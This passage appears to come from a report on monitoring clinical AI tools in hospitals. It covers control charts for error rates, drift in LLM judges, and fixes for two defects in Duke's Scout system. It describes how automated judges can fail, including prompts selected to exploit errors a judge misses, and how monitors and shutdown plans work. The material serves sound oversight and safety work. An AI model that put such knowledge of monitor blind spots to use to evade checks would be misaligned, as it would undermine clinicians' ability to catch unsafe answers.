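With these settings, the CUSUM detects a rise to 8% in 3.6 weeks on average and gives fewer false alarms than the p-chart. It detects a rise to 7% in seven or eight weeks on average, compared with about 14 for the p-chart. Its speed advantage disappears for large changes, since a jump to 15% would usually trigger both charts in the first week.

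Cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts are well established for monitoring patient outcomes. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) designed one to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low Apgar score, a rating of a newborn's condition. From a baseline rate of 5%, that would be a rise to about 7.3%.

Researchers disagree about which control chart is best. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* cites a comparison by Neuburger and colleagues, which found that CUSUM charts quickly detect rises in adverse events. But *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* found in simulations that an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gave significantly earlier feedback than either a CUSUM or a p-chart. An EWMA averages all the results so far, giving recent ones more weight,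 and the researchers found it much easier to interpret than a CUSUM. None of this work involved language models. A CUSUM or an EWMA is probably a good choice for detecting small changes, because both accumulate evidence from successive results.

The calculations assume that answers are independent and equally likely to be wrong. *The I′-chart* reports that the usual limits often fail when counts are high, and favours charts that adjust for the extra variation. A change in the questions can also cause a signal. If more users ask about complex patients, the error rate may rise even if the software has not changed. Separate charts for each risk tier would help show this.

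The time needed for review is a bigger obstacle. At six minutes an answer, reviewing 200 answers a week takes 20 hours. Reviewing only 50 a week raises the p-chart's limit to 14.2% and lowers the weekly chance of detecting a rise to 8% to about 4%.

### When the judge changes

An LLM judge makes it practical to review larger samples, but the judge can change too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of three commercial products that draft visit notes. Changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. If a hospital made such a change halfway through the year, confirmed errors would rise sharply even if the notes were no worse.

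*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-graded answers and having the current judge model regrade them regularly. Because the answers and human grades stay the same, a lasting shift in the judge's grades must come from the judge. In all 60 test runs on non-clinical text, the method correctly attributed a silent switch of the judge's model to the judge.

Li also tested the common practice of repeating a standard significance test on recent results whenever a new result arrives. This raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams where nothing had changed, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. Hospitals should therefore use a method designed for repeated checks.

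A fixed set cannot show whether the judge still works on today's patients and questions. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend combining the fixed set with clinicians' review of fresh cases, and suggest using a CUSUM chart to track how often the clinicians and the judge disagree. They say this proposal still needs testing.

### Monitoring shared capabilities

As the number of uses grows, keeping a separate monitoring chart for each becomes impractical. Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring the model's general capabilities instead, such as summarisation, translation and information retrieval, which many tasks share. They argue that tasks using the same model are likely to share its weaknesses, and that monitoring each task separately can miss them.

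In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to write summaries of hospital stays, consultation notes and discharge instructions for patients. Each task has a few reports of missing information, but too few to stand out. When the hospital combines the reports, it finds that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It then adds a step that shortens the input for all three tasks.

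The statistical argument is sound if the tasks really do share a fault. With 200 audited answers a week from each task and a usual error rate of 5%, the charts would perform as follows:

| What happens | Chance of a signal in a week, one task's p-chart | Chance of a signal in a week, combined p-chart |
|---|---|---|
| All three tasks rise to 8% | 18% for each task | 58% |
| One task rises to 8% | 18% for that task | About 4% |

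Combining results across tasks makes a shared fault much easier to detect, but it hides a fault confined to one task. An average can also give a missing detail in a consultation note the same weight as a missing drug in a patient's discharge instructions.

Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses need individual monitoring. They also acknowledge that their list of capabilities is unfinished, that nobody has set the alarm thresholds, and that one repair may not work for every task. They do not report a hospital that has tried the approach and compared it with task-by-task monitoring.

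For now, it seems best to keep separate charts for tier 3 uses and combine the rest by capability. Retrieval-augmented systems also need results grouped by index, because tasks that use different models can fail together if they search the same broken index. The US Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) notes that most health systems are not yet staffed or funded for comprehensive monitoring. For smaller organisations, Kellogg and colleagues suggest basic safety checks and manual review of a simple sample of summaries.

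### Two defects at Duke

Two faults appeared in Scout at Duke before the system-wide launch in July 2026. Both were repaired, and neither was detected with a control chart.

Clinicians found the first, the dose error described earlier, in April 2026 while evaluating the discharge summary task. For example, a note might prescribe "40 mg daily for five days, then 20 mg daily for five days", and a model that added the two doses would report 60 mg a day.

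Duke banned dose calculations instead of trying to improve the model's arithmetic. Yeh and colleagues report that the developers worked on the correction through May and had it in place by June, first in the task under evaluation, then in the saved version and finally in Scout's general instructions.

Because of the order of those steps, several hundred people who already had access to Scout could have asked it to total a dose before the ban reached the general instructions. A temporary ban for everyone in April would have covered these users while the developers worked on the task. The ban is also only an instruction, which a model may not always follow, so a hospital that copies it should add doses written in prose, like the one above, to its reference set.

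During testing in May, the developers found the second defect, which was in the software around the model. A search component could fail partway through a task and leave Scout without evidence. Scout checked for evidence only at the end of that component's turn, so no later check would have stopped an unsupported answer. Yeh and colleagues describe the fault as rare.

The developers moved the check to just before Scout writes its answer. They also added two regression tests, which are automatic tests for the return of a known fault, to confirm before every release that Scout cannot answer without evidence. Duke also built its error-reporting form in response to the defect.

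An ordinary reference set could easily have missed the search defect, because the defect appeared only when a component failed at a particular moment. To find such faults, testers have to cause failures deliberately, for example by cutting off the search halfway through. Finding the dose defect required clinicians who could recognise a wrong total. It was found in one task and repaired for all of them, which supports monitoring tasks closely and sharing the repairs.

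### Responding to a fault

Imagine that a rebuild of the index on Monday night leaves out nursing notes. On Thursday, a pharmacist questions a 5 mg dose of apixaban for the 82-year-old woman, whose current weight is in one of those notes. The hospital could respond in seven steps:

1. Contain the fault. The owner switches off dose questions for everyone within the hour, before anyone knows the cause.
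2. Identify the affected users and patients. Staff retrieve every answer since Monday night from the logs. They cannot search for answers that cite nursing notes, because the fault removed those citations. If there are 1,500 answers and 60 concern doses, a pharmacist checks those 60 against the charts first and calls the prescriber at once about any wrong dose.
3. Find the cause. The technical owner compares the number of documents of each type before and after the rebuild. If the model gives the right dose when someone pastes in the missing note, the model is not to blame.
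4. Repair the part that failed. Here that means rebuilding the index and adding a check that blocks a new index if any type of document has shrunk sharply. Telling the model to look for recent weights would not help, because the notes are not there to find.
5. Retest. The team reruns the failed question, the reference set and some new cases of the same kind. If the fault still affected 5% of such cases, 59 passes in a row would have only about a 5% chance.
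6. Inform. Everyone who used the affected function learns what went wrong, between which dates, and which answers to recheck. Reports also go to the vendor, the safety team and patients where the rules described earlier require it.
7. Restore the function in stages. Someone who did not make the repair approves each stage, and reviewers sample more answers than usual. Starting the CUSUM at 4 instead of zero shortens the average wait for a signal from 3.6 weeks to about 2.5 if the error rate is still 8%.

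Fixing one fault can make a system worse in other ways, so the retest has to cover more than the original fault. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence, as scored by a judge, by 24.7 percentage points. It also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

They also warn against letting a judge choose the fix. If developers try 20 prompts and keep the one the judge scores highest, they may select for errors the judge doesn't detect. Clinicians who don't know which version produced each answer should make the final comparison, using cases that played no part in choosing the prompt. If the developers revise the prompt in response to the results, they need new cases for the next test.

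### Switching off and working without the system

Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to set safety thresholds before deployment and to plan how they will pause or disable a tool. Deciding in advance makes it easier for the person on duty to act when hundreds of colleagues are using the system. The table suggests some conditions, though no study has tested them:

| What staff find | What to switch off | When to restore it |
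|---|---|---|
| Another patient's data in an answer, or answers written without evidence | The whole system | After a repair and a test that reproduces the original failure |
| A severe error that the same set-up could repeat | That use, for everyone | After the use passes on new cases |
| A new version fails a reference question marked as dangerous | The new version | After it passes repeated runs |
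| A CUSUM signal without a severe error | Tier 3 uses, during the investigation | After staff find and correct the cause, or a larger sample shows the usual error rate |
| Logs have stopped recording | Tier 3 uses | After logging works again and staff have noted the gap |

Returning to an earlier version is the least disruptive option if that version is still available. The vendor may have withdrawn the old model, and an old prompt may not work well with the new one. Before each update, the hospital should therefore confirm that it will be able to return to the earlier version, and for how long.

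If it can't, clinicians need another way to do the work. A plain keyword search of the record can replace some chart questions, and the pharmacist can answer dose questions from the label. Both take longer. In Duke's trial, tasks took about 3.6 minutes more without Scout, so a hospital with 500 tasks a day would need about 30 extra hours of staff time each day. It may have to postpone less urgent work, so managers should decide in advance which tasks can wait.

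A fallback that nobody has tried may not work. Staff may have lost access to an old search tool, or new doctors may never have prepared for a clinic without a generated summary. Switching off one function for an afternoon, as a planned test, would expose such problems at little risk. The test should include any automatic safeguards. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that disabling an automated judge that blocks unsafe answers may remove a protection, so if that judge fails, the system should also stop giving the answers it was checking.
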